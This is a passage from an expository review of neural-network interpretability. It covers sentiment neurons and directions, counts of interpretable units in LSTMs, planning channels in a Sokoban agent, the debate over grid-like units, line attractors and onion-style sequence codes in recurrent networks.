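These correlations are modest, each accounting for only about 11 or 12 per cent of the variation. By comparison, the sentiment neuron's yes-or-no predictions on IMDB are right 92.3 per cent of the time, which for balanced predictions corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85 with the label. UniRep's correlations may be lower partly because it reads the chain from one end. Whether an amino acid ends up in a helix also depends on what follows it, which the network hasn't read yet.

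The number of units searched also matters. Alley and colleagues report p-values of less than 0.00001 for the helix and less than 0.000002 for the sheet. Multiplied by 1,900 units, these become about 0.02 and 0.004, so both results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. But if the true p-values are close to those limits, they correspond to a sample of only about 170 amino acids, counted as independent observations. Neighbouring amino acids usually belong to the same helix or sheet, so the effective sample could be smaller. With 100 independent observations, the best of 1,900 unrelated units would typically reach a correlation of 0.35 by chance.

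The stronger evidence comes from other proteins. Alley and colleagues averaged the neuron's activation at each position along many helices and sheets from different proteins, and found a characteristic pattern. The neuron's activation also identified the helices in an artificial protein designed from scratch. An accidental match in one small sample would probably not have carried over to these other proteins. Still, this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether UniRep uses the neuron to predict amino acids.

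The supplement to the journal version, *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-based deep representation learning* (2019), uses a weighted sum of UniRep's units to predict another property, how exposed each part of a protein is to the surrounding liquid. The prediction had a correlation of 0.38 with the calculated exposure across 348 amino acids of one protein, bovine rhodopsin. UniRep has the same architecture as OpenAI's network, but it doesn't provide a second example of a single unit that performs nearly as well as the whole layer.

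### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

Later work on transformers usually describes sentiment as a direction. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for a sentiment direction in the residual streams of several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small by current standards. Using simple made-up film reviews, they searched for the direction in three ways and got very similar results.

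They then removed the direction while the model was running, a kind of test that the sentiment neuron never received. They used Stanford treebank reviews that the largest Pythia model in the study, with 2.8 billion parameters, classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Replacing the model's value along the sentiment direction with its average, at every word and in every layer, reduced accuracy to 62 per cent; guessing would give 50. Doing the same to random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent. On IMDB reviews, removing the sentiment direction reduced accuracy from 100 to 57 per cent.

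Tigges and colleagues also found that the model collects information about sentiment at punctuation marks. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent. This resembles the sentiment neuron's large changes at the ends of sentences, even though a transformer can attend to earlier words, so it has less need to store a summary.

The three methods found similar directions, but the directions did not affect the model equally. In a smaller Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped their values along a given direction in one layer. The direction optimised for this purpose reversed the model's answer in 53.5 per cent of cases, while a direction from logistic regression, the usual kind of probe, did so in only 16.8 per cent. So a probe can find roughly the right direction and still greatly understate how much the model uses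 it.

Like BERT's final values, the residual stream has no gates for single coordinates, so sentiment is less likely to be concentrated in one. The contrast with the sentiment neuron fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the transformers also learned from general text, where sentiment is less useful than in product reviews. Gates don't guarantee a sentiment neuron either, since researchers have described sentiment in recurrent networks as a movement of the whole state.

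## How many units are interpretable

The sentiment neuron and the number units show that a recurrent network can have a unit dedicated to one property. We can't infer from a few striking units what the rest of the network is like, so we also need to know what share of units are interpretable. That share means little unless the researcher states which units they counted, what test a unit had to pass, and how often something other than a unit, such as a random direction, passes the same test.

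### One network, five rates

Suppose an LSTM has 1,000 units, and a researcher compares them with a list of 50 labelled properties. Forty units follow one property closely, with a correlation above 0.8. Another 160 follow one property loosely, with a correlation between 0.4 and 0.8. Three hundred have correlations in that range with two or more properties. The remaining 500 match nothing on the list, and 100 of these hardly change.

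The researcher also draws random directions and puts them through the same rules. The results might look like this:

| Rule | Units that pass | Random directions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A person can name a pattern in the ten strongest inputs | 700 (70%) | 65% |
| Correlation above 0.4 with at least one property | 500 (50%) | 30% |
| Correlation above 0.4 with exactly one property | 200 (20%) | 10% |
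| Correlation above 0.8 with one property | 40 (4%) | 0.1% |
| The same, and ablation harms predictions that need the property | 15 (1.5%) | under 0.1% |

The first rule gives the highest rate of interpretable units, but this is the weakest evidence that single units are special, because random directions pass the rule almost as often. The rate of 4 per cent is low, but it is stronger evidence because it is 40 times the rate for random directions.

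The choice of units and properties also changes the rates. If the researcher leaves out the 100 units that hardly change, the second rate rises from 50 to 56 per cent. If the researcher also adds 50 properties to the list, some units that matched nothing will match something, which raises the second rate further. But some units that matched exactly one property will match two, which lowers the third rate.

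Researchers can estimate the share of interpretable units in a network by inspecting a random sample. If 20 of 100 sampled units are interpretable, the true share is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. This works only if the researchers choose the sample before seeing what the units do. If they instead search until they find a striking unit, they learn only that the network has at least one.

### The counts that exist

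Most of the counts for recurrent networks come from searches described earlier, but two others come from networks that move around in an environment. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) labels the parts of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) counts units that resemble grid cells, neurons that help mammals keep track of where they are.

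| Study | Passed | Examined | Rule | Kind of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | about 5% | not stated | looked interpretable | personal estimate |
| Kementchedjhieva and Lopez | about 40 (16%) | 256 | meaningful pattern in the five strongest inputs | full survey |
| Bowers and colleagues | 33 (17%) | 200 | letter score above 0.1 or below −0.1 | full survey, letters only |
| Weiss and colleagues | 2 (20%) | 10 | visibly counts | full survey, counting only |
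| Lakretz and colleagues | 2 (0.15%) | 1,300 | removal brings verb agreement down to about chance | full survey, agreement only |
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 4 | two LSTMs | right about a game property on over 97% of steps | full survey, listed properties only |
| Radford and colleagues | 1 | 4,096 | predicts sentiment | stopped at a striking unit |
| Alley and colleagues | 1 | 1,900 | separates helices from sheets | stopped at a striking unit |
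| Taufeeque and colleagues | 75 (78%) | 96 channels | labelled by hand | full survey |
| Banino and colleagues | 129 (25%) | 512 | grid score above 0.37 | full survey, grids only |

The shares run from 0.15 to 78 per cent, and much of that range probably comes from different rules for counting a unit as interpretable. Lakretz and colleagues tested every unit, but only for its effect on verb agreement. Two of the 1,300 units were crucial for agreement, but the other 1,298 may be easy to interpret in some other way, so this isn't the network's rate of interpretable units. The single units found in the review and protein networks show only that each network has at least one interpretable unit.

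The two surveys that looked for any pattern a person could name were Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's and the Sokoban study, and their rates of interpretable units differ by a factor of almost five. The surveys also differ in task, architecture and method, so nobody can tell from them which of these matters most. None of these rates should be assumed to hold for newer recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV, which update their states by different rules.

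### How few neurons are enough

A different question is how few units are enough to predict a property. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied this in LSTMs trained to translate or to predict the next word. They trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from all the neurons, then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the classifier. They combined the L1 penalty, which favours single neurons, with a penalty on squared weights, which helps keep correlated neurons together.

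They then kept only the neurons at the top or bottom of the ranking, and either set all the others to zero without changing the classifier or trained a new classifier on the neurons they had kept. The table gives the percentage of English words classified correctly.

| Neurons kept | Translation, others zeroed | Translation, new classifier | Language model, others zeroed | Language model, new classifier |
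|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 | 72.4 | 89.4 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 | 24.7 | 79.2 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 | 18.4 | 62.4 |

A new classifier trained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of neurons in the translation network classifies four words in five correctly. The same neurons look useless when the original classifier is kept and the other neurons are zeroed, because that classifier gave them little weight when better neurons were available. The zeroing results alone would therefore make the information seem far more concentrated than it is.

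The top neurons' part-of-speech results are less impressive next to a simple baseline. Guessing each word's most common part of speech, without looking at the network, is right 91.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a new classifier that uses the top fifth of the translation network's neurons. So these results may show mainly that a few hundred neurons are enough to recognise most words. Tags for meaning are a better test, since guessing each word's most common tag is right only 84.2 per cent of the time. On those tags, the top tenth of the translation network's neurons reached 85.6 per cent and all of them reached 90.1 per cent.

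For each property, Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the neurons with the largest weights it took to make up a quarter of the property's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen neurons each, full stops fewer than ten, and months of the year only a couple. If the weight had been spread evenly over the translation network's 2,000 neurons, every property would have needed 500. The L1 penalty explains some of this concentration, but the same penalty applied to nouns and months, so the difference between them is still informative.

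The contrast between months and nouns is probably mostly due to there being only twelve months and many more nouns. Nine of the ten words that most activate neuron 1925 are months, and the tenth is "presidential". A neuron can do this by responding to a short list of words. The ten words that most activate another neuron include "no", "not", "nothing", "neither" and "none", but also "appeal". Neurons like these are easy to name, but they may do little more than detect a handful of common words.

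### Units that recur in separate networks

All the rules so far depend on a person to supply a property or recognise a pattern. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, instead looked for important units by checking which ones appeared again when they trained another network. They trained 18 LSTM networks with 500 units per layer, three to translate English into each of five languages and three to reproduce the English sentence. They trained the three networks for each task on different parts of the text.

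If $x_i^m$ is the activation of unit $i$ in network $m$, their simplest score is the unit's strongest correlation with any unit in any other network:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho\!\left(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}\right)\right|$$

The score ignores signs and searches all units because a unit's sign and position can differ between training runs. If single units were no different from random directions, we would have little reason to expect one network's units to match another's.

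Two untrained LSTMs reading the same sentences would have some correlated units, because both would react to common words, so a high score doesn't prove that training produced the unit. But high-scoring units do matter more for translation. In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the 50 highest-scoring units lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-scoring units lowered it by only 2 or 3.

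Bau and colleagues also used a method that finds directions, or combinations of units, that correspond across networks. Removing just five of these directions lowered the score by 15 points, about as much as removing 50 single units. Much of what the networks share therefore lies in directions that no single unit matches.

Many of the units that recur most track simple properties of the input. Of the ten highest-scoring units in the English–Spanish network, three mostly follow the position of a word in the sentence, which explains up to 92 per cent of a unit's variation. Another three depend almost entirely on which word the network is reading. Neither position nor word identity explains half of the variation in any of the other four.

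Some recurring units do have interpretations that people would find interesting. In 13 of the 15 translation networks, the unit that best detects whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets had an F1 between 0.54 and 0.76, and the second best never exceeded 0.44. In the other two, the best unit scored 0.37 or 0.38 and was barely ahead of the second. So most of these networks have a dedicated unit for enclosed text, but even the best one is far from perfect.

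A unit for verb tense also recurred, sometimes with its sign reversed. Its closest matches in the other translation networks were all among the five best units for tense. The networks that only reproduced English had much weaker matches, with correlations of at most 0.33. This is good evidence that the task affects which units appear, because a network can copy a sentence without working out when the events in it take place.

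### Changing tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues then tried to change translations by changing these units. For each word with a given property, say past tense, they set the chosen units to

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is a unit's average activation for the property the word already had, $\mu_2$ is its average for the property they wanted, and $\beta$ sets how far to move the unit. A $\beta$ of −1 puts it exactly at $\mu_2$, and more negative values overshoot. They counted a success if the corresponding word in the Spanish translation had the new property.

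| Change | Units changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | up to 37% |
| Gender | 5 | up to 21% |

The results for tense are striking for a single unit out of 500, and the best setting lowered the BLEU score by only about 2 points. Many of the failures were partial. In attempts to turn the present into the past, 42 per cent of the words ended up with no tensed counterpart.

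The researchers suspect that number and gender were harder to change because the network spreads them over more units. That may be right for number, but there is a simpler explanation for gender. A Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so the network can change the gender only by choosing a different noun, as when it replaced the feminine "partes" with the masculine "partidos". Many nouns have no suitable synonym of the other gender, so the success rate would be low even if one unit encoded gender perfectly.

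Some of the changes were also far outside the units' normal range of −1 to 1. The printed examples set the tense unit to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. At such values, the unit can overwhelm everything else the network has stored about the word. Like clamping the sentiment neuron, these examples show that the unit can influence the output, but not how much the network normally relies on it.

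### Labelling a network that plans

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible, and good players plan ahead. The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each. A channel is like a single unit copied onto every square of the board, with the same weights everywhere. On the 10-by-10 training boards, the 96 channels hold 9,600 numbers, but only the 96 channels need labels.

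The researchers inspected every channel and sorted them by hand.

| What the channel follows | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the player in one direction | 10 |
| The player's next move | 8 |
| Where the targets, boxes or player are | 8 |
| Moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| No label | 21 |

The network stores its plan as a map. For example, a "box down" channel is active on the squares from which the network will push a box downward.

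The 75 labelled channels make up 78 per cent of the total, by far the highest share in these surveys. However, 29 of them combine several directions. If a unit must follow only one thing to count as interpretable, the share falls to 48 per cent.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels with a regression that predicts each channel's activity from the board and the network's later moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.77 for target channels, 0.66 for box-push channels, 0.48 for combined channels and 0.40 for unlabeled channels. By this measure, the combined channels are hardly better understood than the unlabeled ones. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because a simple regression misses some of what channels do, such as holding plans that the network later rejects.

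The researchers also wrote an automatic rule so that they could examine four more networks with different random starts. It counts a channel as a movement channel if the channel predicts future moves of a box or the player in some direction with an AUC above 0.95. By this rule, the original network had 38 movement channels and the others had between 28 and 36, which is 29 to 40 per cent of each network's 96 channels. The rule didn't fully match the hand labels. It gave 31 box channels in the original network, where the researchers had found 20, possibly because some combined channels predict one direction very well. The similar counts across networks are better evidence than the exact percentage, because the same fixed rule produced all of them.

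### Testing the channels

The causal tests on this network are unusually thorough. In the first, the researchers erased what a channel remembered from the previous step but let the network recompute the channel's value from the current board. This keeps the activations closer to normal than fixing them at zero would. They ran this test on the 59 "path channels", which hold future moves in one or more directions, and on the 37 other channels.

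| Channels whose memory they erased | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

When equal numbers of channels from each group are compared, the path channels matter about four times as much as the others. This supports dividing the channels into two groups, but it doesn't test whether any single label is right.

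In a second test, the researchers rewrote channels according to their labels to make the player take a different move. If the "box down" channel is labelled correctly, raising it at a box and lowering the competing channels should make the player push the box down. On 10,000 moves, rewriting the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, but rewriting the channels for the player's own path worked only 53.2 per cent of the time. The researchers explain that the path channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

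Earlier researchers had changed the same network's plans using probes, but less effectively, with success rates of 82.5 per cent for boxes and only 20.7 per cent for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Unusually, editing individual channels gave better control than using fitted probes, as one would expect if the network uses one channel for each direction of movement.

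The plan doesn't persist the way a quotation cell's value does. Replacing the old cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced the number of levels the network solved by about 21 per cent. Doing the same to the forget gate reduced the number by less than 3 per cent, while doing it to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any levels. The network seems to rebuild its plan from the hidden state at every step, so the convenience of separate forget gates can't be the main reason its channels are so readable.

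The game may matter more. A plan in Sokoban consists of moves in four directions on a grid, and each channel of the network has its own copy of that grid. The researchers warn that an ordinary LSTM, or a network trained on another game, might learn something different. There is little reason to expect a figure near 78 per cent in a network trained on text.

### Counting grid-like units

A grid cell is active at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular, or equivalently hexagonal, pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists think grid cells help an animal with path integration, keeping track of its position by adding up its own movements. Banino and colleagues trained a network to do this in a simulated square arena. The network received the animal's speed and turning, and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is active around one spot. After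 15 seconds of movement, its estimate of the animal's position was off by 16 centimetres on average.

To look for grids, the researchers divided the arena into 32 by 32 squares and averaged each unit's activity in every square. They gave each map a gridness score, which compares the map's repeating pattern with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30 or 90, and the score is high when this difference is large. To set a threshold, they moved the active patches of each map to random places and found the score that only 5 per cent of these shuffled maps exceeded. The average threshold across units was 0.37.

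Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2 per cent) were above the threshold. Shuffled maps would have given about 26 units. The researchers trained the network another 100 times and found a similar share every time, with a mean of 23 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

However, the 512 units are in a separate layer that takes the LSTM's 128 hidden values as input. Each unit is a weighted sum of those values plus a constant, so it corresponds to a direction in the LSTM's hidden state. We therefore can't tell from the study's figure how many of the 128 LSTM units are grid-like.

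This may also help to explain why the grid-like units disappeared when the network was trained without dropout. Only further weighted sums lie between this layer and the final softmax, so without dropout its units are no more special than those of the linear network discussed earlier. Dropout changes this by silencing half of the individual units at each step. A network trained without it might still contain grid-like directions that no single unit matches. But this wouldn't explain why dropout leads to hexagons in particular.

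The more serious doubt concerns the baseline. Moving patches around or blurring random noise can each produce a map without a grid. Blurred noise has patches of roughly equal size and spacing, so it can look somewhat hexagonal by chance. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 review of grid-cell theory, mentions concerns that these units are no more grid-like than such noise. If blurred noise passed the threshold about a quarter of the time, the count of 129 would not be evidence of grids, however often it recurred.

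Banino and colleagues also tested whether the units were useful. They built the network into an agent that searches for a goal and stores the network's 512 values from the last time it reached the goal. They expected silencing the quarter of these stored values with the highest gridness to do more harm than silencing a random quarter, and they report evidence consistent with this. That suggests the agent relies on something these units have in common. It doesn't show that this is a hexagonal pattern, since blurred maps of the right size might be just as useful.

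### Whether training to navigate produces grids

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the wider claim that networks develop grid cells because they learn path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the training method and the format of the position output. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had any grid-like units, even though one unit with a grid score above 0.8 was enough for a network to count as having them.

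These figures and the earlier 25 per cent measure different things. Banino and colleagues reported the share of units that scored above 0.37 in one kind of network. Schaeffer and colleagues reported how many networks had at least one unit above 0.8. A network in which 129 units scored 0.6 and the rest scored below 0.37 would be 25 per cent grid-like by the first method and have no grid cells by the second. The stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the difference, however, since Banino and colleagues show units that score 1.18 and 1.15.

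The form of the target made the biggest difference. Grids didn't appear when networks had to report coordinates, or when the simulated place cells had simple bumps of activity. They appeared when each place cell had a bump surrounded by a ring of negative values. One can make such a shape by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one:

$$f(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}, \qquad \sigma_I > \sigma_E$$

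where $d$ is the distance from the cell's preferred spot. Several papers described this function with both heights, $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_I$, equal to 1. But then the two bumps cancel at the centre and the wide one is larger everywhere else, so the target is never positive. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code for those papers used another version, which rescales the two bumps before subtracting. Networks trained on the version in the text developed no grids.

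Even suitable heights rarely worked. In a dense search of the range where theory predicts grids, only one of 1,086 runs scored higher than the networks trained on the rescaled version, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starts did not. The grid spacing also depended on the bump width, which the researcher chooses, so training did not determine the spacing independently.

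Like the share of interpretable units, the share of networks with grids depends on researchers' choices, in this case which 11,000 networks to train. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common. The low share is therefore fairly convincing evidence that learning path integration is not enough to produce grids.

Other training choices affect which shape appears. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, a 2020 preprint, reports hexagonal grids only when training made small, strictly limited adjustments to the weights. With larger adjustments, the grids became four-sided. A gridness score based on 60-degree rotations would be low for these units, although their maps are just as regular. The preprint also reports grid cells in a memoryless network that navigated by sight, so path integration may not be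 necessary either.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue instead that grids depend on specific conditions, so their absence elsewhere is no surprise. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* uses the mathematics of pattern formation to explain when hexagonal grids should appear, and gives an important role to the constraint that units' activity can't be negative. The group's reply to critics, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, disputes the claim that grids are more fragile than earlier work had suggested, and uses the theory to reassess the critics' analysis and simulations. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) restated their objection that networks almost never learn grid-like units unless researchers separately build in the means to produce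 them.

Both sides found hexagonal units in recurrent networks trained on place cells with a negative surround. They disagree about whether this target is a reasonable assumption about the brain or a way of putting the answer in by hand. The 2026 review leans toward the first view and describes several later recurrent networks that developed grid cells when trained to path-integrate. Such networks typically develop a single group of units with the same spacing, whereas the brain has several groups with different spacings.

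## Properties that no single unit carries

A count of interpretable units captures only the properties that individual units represent. A recurrent network can also represent a property in a direction across many units, in the size of its activations, or in how its whole state changes. Every unit may then look uninterpretable even though the network represents the property exactly.

### A signal on the diagonal

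Suppose two cells of an LSTM share two signals. One is $q$, which is +1 inside quotations and −1 outside. The other, $m$, is unrelated, say the tone of the passage, and varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The cells hold

$$A = q + m, \qquad B = q - m$$

| Quotation | Tone $m$ | A | B | $(A+B)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside | 4 | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| outside | 4 | 3 | −5 | −1 |
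| inside | −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| outside | −2 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

Half the sum is always exactly $q$, but each cell alone looks noisy. Its correlation with quotations is only 0.32, and a threshold at zero is right 63 per cent of the time. A's strongest inputs would be passages with an extreme tone, so nobody looking at them would name it a quotation cell.

Ablation works better here. If the network reads quotations from the sum of the two units, zeroing A leaves it with $(q-m)/2$, which has the right sign only 63 per cent of the time. A researcher who ablated every unit would notice both, but might call them quotation units even though tone accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in each.

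Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combination of units, or direction, along which the state varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In this example the first direction is $A-B$, which follows the tone and has 90 per cent of the variance, and the second is $A+B$, which follows the quotations. PCA therefore separates the two signals without labels, but it ranks them by variance, so keeping only the first component would lose the quotation signal entirely.

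### Elman's case against one node per concept

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, applied PCA to a simple recurrent network that predicted the next word in artificial sentences. The sentences used a vocabulary of 23 items and often contained relative clauses, which were sometimes nested. The input did not mark words as nouns, plurals or subjects, so the network had to learn these properties from word order.

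He had two reasons not to expect one node per concept. First, a network has a fixed number of nodes, but a sentence can have several subjects, and nobody can know in advance how many subject nodes the network will need. A fixed number would also put a hard limit on the sentences the network could handle, while people's limits are soft. They find "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded" easier than "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", though the two have the same structure. Second, fixed, discrete concepts understate how varied language is. "Window" is always a noun, but it is the subject of "The window broke" and the object of "The boy broke the window".

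The first argument is about how to design a network, but training can still produce something like a subject node. The Italian LSTMs described earlier had one main long-range store for number and failed when they needed two. This is the kind of hard limit Elman had in mind.

Elman used PCA to show that distributed representations could be analysed, although some researchers at the time took "distributed" to mean "unanalysable". He reported that patterns across the hidden units encoded grammatical relations and the nesting of clauses.

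### Fixed points and line attractors

PCA describes where the state goes but doesn't explain why it stays there, so researchers look for fixed points. For a network with update rule $F$, a fixed point is a state $h^*$ that doesn't change when the input is zero, so $F(h^*, 0) = h^*$.

A linear network with two units is enough to show the idea:

$$A_t = 0.75A_{t-1} + 0.25B_{t-1} + a_t, \qquad B_t = 0.25A_{t-1} + 0.75B_{t-1} + b_t$$

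Without input, any state with $A=B$ stays where it is, so the fixed points form a line. A state off this line halves its distance to the line at every step. A network can use such a line, called a line attractor, to store a running total.

Let "delicious" add 2 to A, let "bland" subtract 2 from B, and let other words add nothing.

| Word | A | B | $(A+B)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
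| soup | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| but | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| bland | 1.13 | −1.13 | 0 |
| bread | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |

The position along the line represents the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones. Unit A would be confusing on its own because it hardly changes at the negative word "bland" and falls most at the neutral word "bread".

In a nonlinear network, researchers approximate the update near each fixed point by a linear one. The effect of a word $x$ on the state $k$ steps later is then

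$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a^\top J x)$$

Here $Jx$ is the immediate push from the word. The vector $\ell_a$ measures how much of that push enters mode $a$, $r_a$ is the direction in which the mode moves the state, and $\lambda_a$ is the factor by which the effect shrinks or grows at each step. The example has two modes, one along the diagonal with a factor of 1 and one across it with a factor of 0.5. A decaying mode falls to 37 per cent of its initial size after $1/|\ln|\lambda_a||$ steps, which is about 1.4 steps for a factor of 0.5 and 1,000 steps for a factor of 0.999.

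A line attractor can also run along a single unit, such as an LSTM cell that holds whatever value it stores. Finding a line attractor therefore doesn't rule out an interpretable unit.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for fixed points in networks trained to label reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of network (LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and another gated design) on each of three collections of reviews. When they plotted the activity of every unit in an LSTM over the first 150 words of a review, the curves looked impossible to interpret.

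The state as a whole was much simpler. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance across 1,000 test reviews. The states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions. To find fixed points, the researchers started from states the network had actually visited and adjusted them to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2$$

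where $N$ is the number of units. The roughly 500 points they found lay along a curve, and the curve ran in the direction that the output layer reads.

Positive words pushed the state one way along this curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has around 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from its beginning to its end. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

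The networks' accuracy supports this. A classifier that ignores word order scored 88.5 per cent on IMDB reviews, and all four recurrent networks did slightly worse. On Yelp, the gated networks beat that classifier by 1.7 to 2.5 points, so they must have used something besides a count on that dataset.

The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated over a review, and a network run entirely on the approximation classified much worse. The researchers attribute this to the approximation, because a linear network trained from scratch came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM.

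This account is compatible with the sentiment neuron, because these networks learned from sentiment labels, while the network with the neuron learned to predict characters. The researchers also judged the units from a plot, so they did not rule out a unit that follows the line. Correlating each unit's activation with position along the line would have been a better test.

A network that only counted positive and negative words would misclassify "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. A GRU trained on this task had a line attractor for the total and quickly decaying modes for the two modifiers. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, captured word order with a different approximation, in which each word multiplies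 the old state by its own matrix $M$ and adds its own vector $g$. After "not good" the state contains $g(\text{good}) + M(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$, and after "good not" it contains $g(\text{not}) + M(\text{not})\,g(\text{good})$. Terms of this kind reflected negation and intensification in the networks they trained.

With three classes, the line becomes a triangle, and with four it becomes a tetrahedron. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which $N$ classes give a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions.

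### A sequence stored by size

A researcher can still read a property from a direction when a network uses a line attractor, but this doesn't work in some other networks. Suppose a network has to store three letters, each an "a" or a "b". It represents "a" by the vector (1, 0) and "b" by (0, 1), multiplies the first letter's vector by 1, the second's by 0.1 and the third's by 0.01, and adds the results. The sequence "bab" becomes (0.1, 1.01).

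To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the letter with the largest value, "b", and subtracts that letter's contribution. This leaves (0.1, 0.01), so the next letter is "a", and subtracting its contribution leaves "b". The code is exact, but no direction gives the second letter. The second letter is "a" when the first unit is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11, and "b" when it is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01. No single threshold separates the two groups, and the best one is right for six of the eight sequences. Adding a second direction doesn't help, because the two units always add up to 1.11.

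In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found codes like this in GRUs trained to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. They call these codes onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time. All the networks learned the task, with accuracy ranging from 95 per cent for those with 48 units to 100 per cent for those with 128 or more.

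The researchers tested three hypotheses by editing the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited version. The first is that each position has its own set of directions. The second is that each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own set. The third is that a symbol's position determines the size of its contribution. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

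| Units in the GRU | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Only the third hypothesis works for the smallest networks. When the researchers fixed the parameters that let the size vary with position, the success rate for 64 units fell to 21 per cent. Probes that read the whole sequence from the state at once, including a nonlinear one, also failed on these networks, while a probe that read and removed one symbol at a time was 98 per cent accurate. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher assumed the wrong kind of code.

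Lack of space probably explains why the 64-unit network does not give each combination of symbol and position its own perpendicular direction. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and 64 units allow only 64 such directions. In this network all the gates close gradually and together, which shrinks each new symbol a little more than the last. In the 1,024-unit network, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, so particular units store particular positions, as the earlier argument about gates would suggest for a GRU with enough units.

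Edits by size also work on the large networks, even though those store positions in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the large networks' gates also close in sequence, so a flexible set of sizes can imitate them. A successful edit alone therefore doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence is better for the small networks because the rival edits fail there. The researchers didn't test LSTMs or natural text. A code that has to be decoded in order would also be of little use to a network that needs the fifth symbol first.

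### Letters multiplied by positions

The onion code multiplies each symbol by a number for its position. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August, test a more general form of multiplication. They give every symbol $i$ in a structure a vector $f_i$, called its filler, and give its position a vector $r_i$, called its role. The state is then

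$$W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

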